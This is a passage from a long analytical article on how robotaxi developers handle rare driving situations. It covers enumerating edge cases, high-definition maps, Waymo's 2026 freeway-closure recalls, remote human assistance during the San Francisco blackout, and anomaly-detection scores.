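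The comparison with learner drivers is a little unfair, because a sixteen-year-old has already spent years learning about water, animals and other people before the first lesson. A vision-language model has a similar advantage. A flooded street may be missing from a company's driving data but appear in thousands of news photographs, with captions that explain the danger. Rarity is much less of an obstacle if the relevant probability is a scene's share of all the model's training data, rather than its share of driving.

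But knowledge about a scene doesn't guarantee the right action. Waymo wrote in its recall report that its cars "reasoned" that they should move out of a school bus's way. Whatever kind of software did this, it applied a sensible rule about not blocking buses at the wrong moment. A model with more general knowledge would have to choose among more such rules in a fraction of a second.

Neither Liu and Feng nor Mobileye reports how often a reasoning model drives correctly through scenes missing from its driving data. Mobileye uses such a model more cautiously in Meteor, which works on recorded footage, where a slow answer does no harm and the program can check a wrong one against other clips.

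### Whether the tail can be listed

Mobileye concludes that the long tail of rare cases is huge but "enumerable" with the right tools, citing examples such as passengers spilling out of a bus and an aeroplane on the road. Koopman, by contrast, warns of a heavy tail of surprises, in which fixing a thousand of them could make little difference to a fleet.

Part of the disagreement is about what "enumerable" means. Mobileye makes a good case that a program can name a failure once it has appeared in the data, and that the name is useful because engineers can search for it and generate more examples. That would be better than waiting for the same accident to happen again, but it doesn't show that anyone can list every failure. Meteor starts from the model's failures on its training data, so it can't work from a circumstance that has never appeared there. A generator can add snow to a known scene,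 but a person or program has to come up with the scene first.

Mobileye's definition also makes the claim look stronger than it is. Mobileye defines a reproducible error as one that the program can name, and counts an odd failure that doesn't recur in similar clips as bad luck. Ignoring such failures protects training from mislabelled images, but if the tail is as heavy as Mobileye assumes, many real dangers will also appear only once, with no similar clips to confirm them. Under the Good-Turing rule, those single appearances are the best evidence of how much remains unseen, but Meteor may discard them as noise.

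A direct test would be to freeze the list of named scenarios and have people, rather than Meteor, sort the following year's failures. On premise 2, Mobileye would be right if nearly all of the failures fitted a listed scenario, and Koopman would be right if a steady share didn't. Mobileye's essays don't report what share of new failures fit an existing scenario.

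## What maps made in advance can and cannot cover

A developer can survey an odd junction once and store the correct interpretation in a high-definition map, so it doesn't have to teach its cars to interpret every such junction. These maps handle this part of the long tail very well. Premise 3, that such maps cannot cover unusual circumstances, is about the rest of it.

### How a high-definition map is made and used

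A survey car with lidar, cameras, satellite positioning and motion sensors drives down each street, usually several times. Software lines up the overlapping laser scans to form a three-dimensional model of the street and removes whatever moved between passes, such as traffic. Software and human editors then trace the edges of each lane in the model, record which lanes connect across a junction, and mark stop lines, crosswalks and speed limits. They also record which traffic signal controls which lane, which is often hard to tell from a moving car.

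During a trip, the car first has to find its position on the map. Its motion sensors and satellite receiver give a rough estimate, and the software then tests many candidate positions near it:

p(x | z, m) ∝ p(z | x, m) × p(x)

Here x is a candidate position, z is the live scan and m is the map. The term p(x) is how plausible the position was before the scan, and p(z | x, m) is how likely the scan would be if the car were there and the map were right. The best candidate is usually within about ten centimetres of the car's true position. Satellite positioning alone can be off by several metres among tall buildings, and an American freeway lane is only about 3.7 metres wide.

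The planning software then uses the labels to predict what the car will encounter. It knows the shape of the lane beyond a blind bend and can check the exact spot where a traffic signal should be. The live sensors still have to detect the signal's colour and everything that moves.

### Rare places and rare moments

Some circumstances are rare because few places have them. A five-way junction with a signal behind a tree is unusual, but it stays the same from day to day. Once a survey team has labelled it on the map, every car in the fleet can use the label, including cars that have never been there.

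Test driving is slow because a car has to wait for each surprise to turn up. Mapping streets in advance avoids that wait. If the surprises facing Koopman's long-list car were fixed features of streets, a survey team could find nearly all of them by driving down every street. Public roads in the United States total a little over 4 million miles, about as far as Waymo's fleet drives in a week.

The map also helps when a permanent feature is temporarily hard to see. A lorry may hide a signal, or a power cut may turn it off, but the map still shows that a signal is there, so the car can slow down. A school zone is on the map even if its sign has fallen over.

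Other circumstances are rare because they don't last. Cones, detours, crashes, crowds, water and a person directing traffic can appear almost anywhere. If a hazard lasts for time L and a report of it takes time d to reach the cars, the map covers a fraction 1 − d/L of the hazard's duration, or none of it if d is longer than L. The durations below are only illustrations.

| Hazard | Lasts | Covered by a map updated after 24 hours | Covered by a report after 10 minutes |
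|---|---|---|---|
| Long roadworks | 60 days | 98 percent | almost 100 percent |
| Overnight lane closure | 8 hours | none | 98 percent |
| Crash | 45 minutes | none | 78 percent |
| Officer directing traffic | 20 minutes | none | 50 percent |

The last column gives a best case, because somebody has to notice the hazard and describe it correctly before the ten minutes can start. Planned closures are the exception, because the highway agency decides on them days ahead and a map could in principle show them before they start. The US Department of Transportation has promoted a common data format for publishing them, the Work Zone Data Exchange. A published closure may still start late or move to a different lane.

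Maps can also help with temporary hazards that keep returning to the same spots. Updated maps were part of Waymo's interim remedy in its flood recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA noted in its acknowledgement of the recall that all of them had the update by 20 April. A map could mark low stretches of road that often flood, but that might not have helped on Oak Street in November, where the water came up through manholes.

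### When the map and the road disagree

Map-change detection is the task of noticing that the map no longer matches the street. Positioning does not reliably reveal such changes, because buildings, kerbs and poles dominate the match between sensor data and map, and a row of cones barely affects it. A car can therefore locate itself to within a few centimetres in a lane that closed an hour ago.

A more direct method compares the map's labels with what the cameras show. *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) introduced the first public dataset for this, collected over nine months by an autonomous fleet in six North American cities. It has more than 7.8 million images, but only about 200 of its roughly 1,000 recorded drives contain a real change to the map. These were too few to train on, so the researchers altered the maps instead. Deleting a crosswalk from the map, for example, makes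 an ordinary photograph of that street show a crosswalk that has "appeared". Networks trained on these artificial changes could also recognise real ones. The work concentrates on lane markings and crosswalks, however, so the networks may have learned little about cones.

When the map and the sensors disagree, the software has to choose which to rely on. Suppose the map is right about 999 of every 1,000 stretches of lane, and the detector flags 95 percent of real changes and 1 percent of unchanged stretches. It will then raise about one true alarm and ten false ones per 1,000 stretches. A car that always followed the map would be right in about ten of those eleven cases, but would drive into roadworks in the other. Slowing down at every alarm is the better policy if driving into roadworks is more than about ten times as bad as slowing down unnecessarily.

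When the map and the cameras disagree, slowing suddenly on a freeway can be dangerous, and so can changing lanes late. The best response is often one that would be safe whichever source is right, such as slowing down early and moving to a lane that both show as open.

If a second car in the fleet independently flags the same stretch of road, the chance that the change is real rises from about 9 percent to about 90 percent. However, cars with the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual increase is smaller.

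### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to Fox News. Its vehicles began having trouble with closed lanes the following spring. Waymo gave its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed in June and amended on 2 July.

On 11 April, one Waymo drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and five more did so on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including "improved awareness and response to freeway closures". On 18 May, seven of its cars in the Bay Area drove between closure cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 cars with its fifth-generation system.

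The new software was meant to recognise construction zones more reliably, give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo installed it between 16 and 29 June, and freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, writes that both the fifth- and sixth-generation systems were involved. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that were closed for construction and marked with cones.

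These were apparently the three cars that entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates this to 5 November, which would put it before the update. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places it in the previous week, which fits the recall report's date of 9 November.

The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in a rolling roadblock. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it, according to Rivers. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from freeways under both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The department called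 the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones despite the earlier restrictions and fixes (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, but continued testing there with trained specialists at the wheel. It described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports no timetable.

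Waymo filed the second closed-lane recall on 19 November, for all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. It attributed the problem to "unusual circumstances" and reported no collisions or injuries. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the company was still working on a remedy.

Eleven entries in 40 days is about one every four days. Nobody has published how many closures the cars passed correctly in that time, so the failure rate is unknown, but lane closures are common on American freeways.

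### What part the map played

Nothing in Waymo's explanations indicates that the cars followed an outdated map into the cones. In the June recall report, the company said the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The report never mentions maps. The November fault was "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Wilkins credits this wording to the DMV but links to the recall report. These are failures of perception and judgement. A map that showed the lane as open could have made them more likely, but there is no public evidence that it did.

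There is a better case that the map, or something like it, could have prevented some of the entries. Waymo described the Phoenix construction zones as "pre-planned", so somebody knew about those closures before the cars arrived. The June remedy included operational changes to identify such zones better and keep cars out of them, which could mean adding closures to the map or routing cars around them. "Reduce exposure" in the November update sounds like the same approach. If it was, either the closure near Burlingame was missing from the list of closures or the cars failed to act on it.

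Sharing live reports between cars wouldn't necessarily have helped either, because a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one won't report the closure. At least 15 of the 24 entries listed in the two recalls happened on three days (19 April, 18 May and 9 November), so the first car into a closure could in principle have warned the others to stay away.

These cases support premise 3, but they complicate the usual reason for it. Advance information about temporary hazards can exist, and a company that collects it diligently could probably avoid many planned closures. The car still needs to recognise closures the company doesn't know about, and in these cases it had trouble recognising cones and signs right in front of it.

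### Driving without a detailed map

Some developers avoid high-definition maps. Their cars use an ordinary navigation map to choose a route and work out lanes, signals and junctions from live sensor readings. Tesla is the best-known example. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors in 2019 that relying on high-precision maps makes a driving system brittle, because the system can't adapt when the road changes. Wayve, a London company, trains a single end-to-end model and has demonstrated it in cities in Europe, North America and Japan without surveying the streets first.

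Driving without maps appeals to companies partly because it saves the cost of surveying each new city and keeping the survey up to date. There is also a safety argument. A system trained with a map can learn to rely on it, because the map is nearly always right. A system trained without one has to learn to read the road itself, including when the road has changed, so by this argument it would be better at noticing cones.

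That is plausible, but there is little evidence from the road. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and the crash rates it has published mostly concern cars with a human driver supervising, so they can't be compared with Waymo's driverless record. Waymo's record also doesn't show that its cars are safe because of maps, since they also have more kinds of sensors and keep to tighter operating limits.

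Research on online mapping, in which software draws a local map from live sensor data, gives a more direct measurement. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2024) examined the two public datasets that most of this work relies on. More than 80 percent of the validation and test samples in nuScenes, and 40 percent in Argoverse 2, came from within five metres of a training location. Software could therefore score well by recognising a street and recalling its layout, much as a car with a stored map does. When the researchers separated the training and test streets, some methods lost more than 45 points of mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how completely and accurately the software draws lane lines and crossings. Newer systems may well do better, but a car without a stored map can still depend on its software having been trained on the same street.

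Supporters of maps reply that a map is one more independent check. If the cameras miss one stop sign in 1,000, and the map omits one in 1,000 for unrelated reasons, both will fail at only about one sign in a million. The argument is strong for permanent features, because glare and hidden signs have little to do with surveying errors. It is weaker around roadworks, which make the map wrong and the road confusing at the same time. Unless somebody has added a coned-off lane to the map, the map provides no second check, and the car has to spot the cones just as a car without a map does.

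## What remote human assistance can and cannot cover

A car that finds cones where its map shows an open lane can request help from a remote human. According to Premise 4, remote helpers can't cover every unusual circumstance. Whether they can help depends largely on whether the car requests it and how many other cars are requesting help at the same time.

The most detailed public account of remote assistance comes from letters that Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, and six other developers sent to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026.

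### One request, step by step

Suppose a Waymo finds a lorry stopped in its lane and can't tell whether the lorry is parked or queueing. The car sends a question to a shared pool of agents, and Waymo's system assigns it to a free agent certified for that type of question. The agent looks at the camera views and either answers the question or suggests a path round the lorry. The car checks the suggestion against its own sensor readings, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's published videos, a car delays a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist is about to enter the path. The agent then takes the next request, which can come from any car.

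Remote agents don't watch the cars between requests. According to Waymo's letter, the cars resolve the vast majority of requests on their own before an agent answers, so the number of requests overstates how much help the cars get.

All of this is advice, whereas in remote driving a person elsewhere steers and brakes over a video link, so any delay in the link also delays the braking. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on the companies' replies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 miles an hour travels about four metres in that time. The lag matters much less if the car does its own braking and the remote person only has to tell it whether a road is closed.

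| Company | Where the helpers work | One-way delay | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) | Only to move it to the shoulder, at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | not disclosed | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Zoox | several US centres | 333 ms at worst | No |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
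| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | not disclosed | No |

By February 2026, Waymo had used its 2 mph tool only in training. Tesla's staff can take direct control only after every other option has failed, and the car must be stationary when they take over.

### How many helpers, and how often they help

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. About half of its agents were in the Philippines. A separate team in the United States deals with crashes, police and towing. If Waymo had kept 70 agents on duty as its fleet grew to 4,488 cars, each would now cover 64.

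All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles ask for help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret but said requests per mile had fallen materially over time. May Mobility said companies measure this differently and that a comparison could mislead.

The best-known figures come from Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed its robotaxi business. In November 2023, the New York Times reported that Cruise staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that its cars were getting remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time, which would keep 20 to 40 helpers busy for every 1,000 cars on the road. Koopman thinks the news should not have caused a scandal, because other companies also relied on people, and for good reason.

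How often Waymo's cars request help is hard to infer from its staffing figure. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 miles an hour, or 340 miles an hour for each of the 70 agents on duty. If each answer took 30 seconds of an agent's time, the agents could answer one question every 2.8 miles by working without a break. The real rate is probably much lower, since a help desk needs spare capacity, but the published numbers don't rule out a rate like Cruise's.

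### Koopman's four conditions

Koopman describes today's robotaxis as a hybrid of computer and human driver. He argues that the hybrid is safe only if four things go right:

- The car knows when to ask for help.
- The helper understands the scene.
- The helper has enough time and control to sort it out.
- The helper doesn't make mistakes that the car has no way to catch.

Machine-learning software tends to be overconfident in situations unlike its training data, so it may not request help when it most needs it. Koopman gives the example of freshly poured concrete, which cars from two robotaxi companies have driven into. The closed freeway lanes of 2026 may be another example, since Waymo said its software had failed to recognise some of them, but Paoletto doesn't mention whether the three cars near Burlingame requested help.

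The worst known case happened in San Francisco in October 2023, when a human-driven car threw a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then pulled over, as it was designed to do after a crash, and dragged her underneath it. According to Koopman, it did not wait for remote help before moving.

Koopman also warns against treating few requests for help as a sign of success. A company can lower its request rate by making its cars drive better, or by making them less likely to ask for help when they should. Waymo's falling rate could reflect either, though better driving is the more likely explanation given its crash record. Asking too often is also a problem, because false alarms use up helpers' time.

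A live video feed may not show a remote helper what matters. Koopman's examples include a pedestrian on the ground, who may have tripped or been hit, and a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile back. The helper may need to replay the last minute of video before answering, while the car waits in traffic.

Remote agents can misjudge even a simple scene. The agent who wrongly answered "No" about the school bus in Austin saw it in clear weather and daylight, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. Markey's staff wondered whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or saw outdated video. The licence is an unlikely explanation, because the NTSB places the agent in Novi, Michigan, and the agents whom Waymo allows to work on a foreign licence are in the Philippines. A typical delay of 150 milliseconds would not hide the stop arms either, since they were still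 out when the car drove off. The investigators have not yet explained the error.

An attentive driver may need ten seconds to take over on an empty road. Koopman suggests 45 seconds or a minute if things are going badly wrong in front of the car, and perhaps longer for someone who can't hear or feel what is happening. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 0.8 miles in 45 seconds.

Remote help therefore can't prevent most collisions, and Waymo says it isn't meant to. In Santa Monica, a Waymo going at 17 miles an hour braked but still hit a schoolchild, causing minor injuries. The remote agent acted only afterwards, calling 911 and later directing the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

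A remote helper may be unable to act even with plenty of time. San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a robotaxi out of their way with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it releases the controls and a firefighter has to drive the car away.

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. That is believable when a remote assistant suggests a path, because the car's sensors can detect a cyclist in the way, but much less believable when the assistant answers a question of fact. If a car needs help to tell whether a light is red, its own software is uncertain, so it has little basis for overruling the reply. Koopman cites a case in San Francisco in which a remote assistant told a Waymo that a red light was green. The car entered the junction and collided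 with a vehicle that had the right of way, though nobody was seriously hurt. The Austin car had the same problem with the school bus.

Companies can reduce these errors. Waymo suspends an agent's certificate immediately after a mistake and retrains the agent, and it recertifies all agents every six months. It could also ask two agents the same question when the answer is critical, but this would double the work, and two people looking at the same poor picture may make the same mistake.

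Koopman says that every robotaxi incident in the news is a failure of one of his four conditions, but this reads the conditions too broadly. The Santa Monica crash would count as a failure to ask for help in time, although no remote helper could have answered before the car reached the child.

### When many cars ask at once

Staffing for a normal day is cheap. The average number of helpers busy at any moment is

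busy helpers = cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per request / 3,600

If 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, about 8 helpers are busy on average. Requests arrive irregularly, so the company needs a few more people than that. With 12 on duty and requests arriving at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of under two seconds.

If a storm made each car request help ten times an hour, and the requests were harder and took 60 seconds each, about 167 helpers would be busy at a time, 20 times as many as before.

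If only the original 12 staff are on duty, they can answer 12 questions a minute. Suppose each car drives for about six minutes between questions and stands still until it gets an answer. Within a quarter of an hour, about 850 of the 1,000 cars would be stationary. The number would settle at around 930, with each car waiting well over an hour for every reply. Doubling the staff to 24 would get only about 70 more cars moving.

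Cars can share remote agents cheaply because those in different places usually need help at different times. A large pool of agents serving many cities can also handle a small local emergency, but not an event that leaves most of a big fleet needing help at once. Koopman calls this a common-cause failure, because cars with the same software all react alike to a blackout, while human drivers react in many different ways. He told Junko Yoshida in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that even if 98 percent of 1,000 cars handle a situation correctly, many will still be in trouble.

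Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote helpers are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, adds staff or moves work to another centre. Reducing new trips would keep the queue of cars waiting for help from growing, but would not help the cars already in it.

### The San Francisco power outage

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation left 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco without power, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark over a wide area. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco at the time, and the outage also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

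Waymo's software already treated a junction with dead traffic signals as a four-way stop, but the cars could also ask a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a statement published three days later, explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that it detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. It started calling cars back at about 3 pm because some of its own facilities had also lost power. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. The remote agents fell behind, and some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55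 pm and told its cars to park or return to their depots.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the commission defines as a car standing for at least two minutes and being unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96 percent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining cars by hand, in at least 63 cases according to SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority.

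Waymo says that some of the 1,593 stops had ordinary causes, such as a traffic jam, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If half of the stops happened at dark signals, roughly one crossing in nine involved a wait of two minutes or more. Waymo has still not disclosed the rate of requests. At the storm rate calculated above, 829 cars would have kept about 138 helpers busy, twice as many as Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later.

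San Francisco's reply to the filing, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), describes the effects on everyone else. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and a quarter of them involved more than one car. Three held up the fire department:

- Crews reached the substation fire at 2:20 pm and had to move a Waymo to make room for other fire engines.
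- A stalled Waymo stopped an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 pm. Staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 and were still asking when help would arrive at 5:55. The ambulance was 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo blocked Grant Avenue as crews responded to a fire nearby, although dispatchers had already sent two messages telling robotaxi companies to avoid the area. A dispatcher who called the hotline at 5:43 pm was still on hold ten minutes later.

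Stalled Waymos also blocked public transport in at least seven places, once for 41 minutes. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. Eventually the mayor contacted the company's executives himself. Both forms of human backup had therefore failed, because the hotline staff were as overloaded as the remote staff who responded to the cars.

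The city's timeline also fits poorly with Waymo's account of a quiet afternoon. The car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before the surge in requests, and calls to the hotline began at about 3 pm. Suspending the service did not clear the streets quickly either, as most reports came in between 6 and 8 pm.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith considered several possible causes before Waymo gave its explanation. The cars might have lost their connection or rejected the agents' suggestions. Or the company might have managed the queue of requests badly, so that delays grew faster than the shortage of staff alone would explain. Waymo's account supports overload but doesn't rule out poor queueing. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. In that case, the order in which agents answer requests matters, because helping the car at the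 back of a jam achieves nothing until the one at the front has moved.

At a city hearing in March, Waymo's managers said they hadn't acted sooner because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

Waymo's main changes reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote staff. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. The company also told the hearing that it had given hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. It would not say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

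Marking the region is a sensible fix, and much cheaper than keeping a hundred extra people on standby. Like a temporary map entry, it works only if somebody recognises the event and knows what the cars should do about it. A blackout mark wouldn't help with an earthquake that cracked the roads, or with the floods that stranded several Waymos in the same city eleven months later.

### What regulators did

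The Public Utilities Commission raised the outage at a conference on 9 January 2026. Waymo at first refused to reveal the number of stoppages, claiming it was confidential, and a judge reprimanded the company. It published the figure three weeks later but reserved the right to withhold such data in future. San Francisco then asked the commission to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, joint exercises with city agencies, and reports of the location and duration of every stoppage. City supervisors could question Waymo in March, but they have no power to regulate it.

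California's Department of Motor Vehicles announced new rules on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an order. A company that violates the rules can lose its permit. The rules also set standards for remote staff. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that companies must report immobilised vehicles, and that police have been able to issue notices of alleged traffic violations since 1 July.

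These rules were only partly a response to the outage, since a state law on robotaxis at emergency scenes was already in place. They address the city's complaint about the hotline, but the 30-second limit covers calls from first responders, not requests from the cars. The cars were stranded because their requests sat in a queue. No federal standard for remote assistance existed when Markey's office published its report in March.

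### Optional advice or part of the driving

The companies describe remote help as useful but not essential to safety. Aurora says that if nobody answers, its lorry should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla says its system can drive safely in common and uncommon situations without remote help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that the car decides whether to use a remote agent's advice. Waymo's letter adds that a car may request help even when it could confidently proceed alone.

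Koopman considers remote help indispensable rather than optional "phone a friend" advice. In his view, helpers supply the common sense that machine learning lacks. He would call any remote assistance that affects a vehicle's movement "driving", because an assistant who reports a green light has in effect decided that the car should enter the junction.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as managing without help. A car that gets no answer and parks safely at the kerb did not need help to stay safe, although its passenger still has to find another ride. The outage is harder to reconcile with the companies' account. According to Waymo's filing, cars that have sent a query about a dark signal wait until an agent responds, so a car standing in a junction at 5:30 that evening could reject the answer but had to wait for it.

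Smith considers what such pauses mean, legally and technically, for a system's level of driving automation, as defined by the engineering body SAE International. At level 4, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain and, if something goes wrong, reaches a minimal risk condition without human help. At level 3, it may rely on a person to take over on request. Waymo describes its system as level 4, which Smith accepts if a car waiting for help either keeps driving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition. If it pauses in a live traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label.

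A level 3 system hands the driving to a person, whereas Waymo's agents answer a question while the car continues to drive itself. A car that stops in its lane has arguably reached a stable stopped state, which may be enough to count as a minimal risk condition under the current wording. Smith's main complaint is that this wording is too loose, and he has been pressing for a minimum standard for four years. If the standard required a car to get out of traffic whenever an answer was slow to arrive, a shortage of remote agents would mostly delay passengers instead of ambulances. However, the car would still have to find a safe place to stop without help, in the same conditions that had confused it.

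## How anomaly detection works in a car

Before a car can request advice from a remote helper, or pull over because no answer comes, it must detect that something is wrong. Anomaly detection is meant to do this. A detector calculates a score s(x) for each input x, such as a camera image or a small patch of one, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Researchers have found many ways to calculate s(x), but each misses some kinds of anomaly.

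### What counts as an anomaly

Bogdoll's Karlsruhe dissertation, *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2025), separates external anomalies from internal ones. An external anomaly is something in the car's surroundings whose "representation has low likelihood" under the distribution of the training data. An internal anomaly starts inside the system and makes its output wrong, whether or not something outside triggered it. Bogdoll also sorts anomalies into levels, using a scheme that Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues developed.

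| What is unusual | Level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The input as a whole | Physical or domain | Glare that overexposes the image, or a city under snow |
| An object | Object | Lost cargo on the road |
| An arrangement of familiar objects | Scene | People on a billboard |
| Behaviour over time | Scenario | A sudden hard stop by the car ahead |
| The system itself | Hardware, input, model or deployment | Dead pixels, wrong training labels or a badly calibrated network |

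An anomaly can be both external and internal. A pedestrian in a costume is an external anomaly if the training data had no costumes, and also an internal one if the network fails to detect the person. If the network can't determine whether an ordinary pedestrian is moving, the anomaly is only internal. Waymo's failures around school buses in Austin also look mostly internal, because a stopped bus with flashing lights isn't a strange object or arrangement.

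The word "representation" matters in Bogdoll's definition because the same moment can be likely under one description and unlikely under another. In Koopman's example of the road worker with the loose stop sign, each patch of the scene is likely, but the way the patches are arranged is unlikely. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) describe a similar case, cars loaded on a trailer, which they found while searching lidar recordings for errors that their list of known causes could not explain.

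An anomaly is not always dangerous. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) point out in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* that a strange object far from the road is an anomaly but gives the car no difficulty. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) give the example of a new kind of road sign that requires drivers to stop in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also means stop, the car still stops.

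### Confidence and energy scores

A classifier is a network that assigns an object to one of a fixed list of classes. Its last layer gives each class i a raw score zᵢ, called a logit. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

The simplest anomaly score is one minus the highest probability. A common alternative is the energy, which uses the total instead of the shares:

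E = −ln(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

Familiar inputs tend to have low energy, meaning a large negative number. The table compares the two scores for a three-class classifier with invented logits.

| Object | Logits (car, pedestrian, cyclist) | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 9, 2, 1 | 99.9 percent | −9.0 |
| Mattress on the road | 4, −3, −4 | 99.9 percent | −4.0 |
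| Person wheeling a bicycle | 1, 3, 2.8 | 51 percent | −3.7 |

For the mattress, e⁴ is 54.60, e⁻³ is 0.05 and e⁻⁴ is 0.02, which add up to 54.67. The probability of "car" is 54.60 / 54.67, or 99.9 percent, and the energy is −ln(54.67), or −4.0. For the real car, the three terms are 8,103, 7.4 and 2.7. The probability is again 99.9 percent, but the energy is −9.0.

The network gives the car and the mattress the same confidence score because softmax depends only on the gaps between the logits, which are 7 and 8 in both cases. It has no output for "none of these", so it classifies a mattress that looks only faintly like a car, but even less like a person or a cyclist, as a car with near certainty. Electric scooters caused a milder version of this problem when they first appeared. According to Abrecht and colleagues, many training sets had no scooter riders, so a detector would generally classify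 them as pedestrians.

An alarm that triggers when the highest class probability is below 90 percent would catch the person wheeling a bicycle but miss the mattress. An alarm that triggers when the energy is above −6 would catch both. Neither would catch an unknown object with the logits 9, 2 and 1, because the network would assign it to a known class with high confidence. In one of Bogdoll's simulations, for example, a lidar network classed most of a cow as a car, with no less certainty than it had about the ground.

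Rahmani and colleagues describe several refinements. ODIN rescales the logits and slightly alters the input, which tends to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. ReAct caps unusually large values inside the network, because unfamiliar inputs often produce them. Rejected by All gives a pixel a high anomaly score if the pixel fits none of the known classes.

These scores take almost no extra computing time because the classifier has already produced the logits. But they use only the last step of the calculation, after the network has discarded most of the information that distinguished the mattress from a car.

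### Distance from the training data

The layers before the last one turn an image into a feature vector, a list of hundreds of numbers that describes its contents. Images with similar contents usually have similar vectors, so a detector can measure how far a new vector z lies from the vectors of the training images:

s(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

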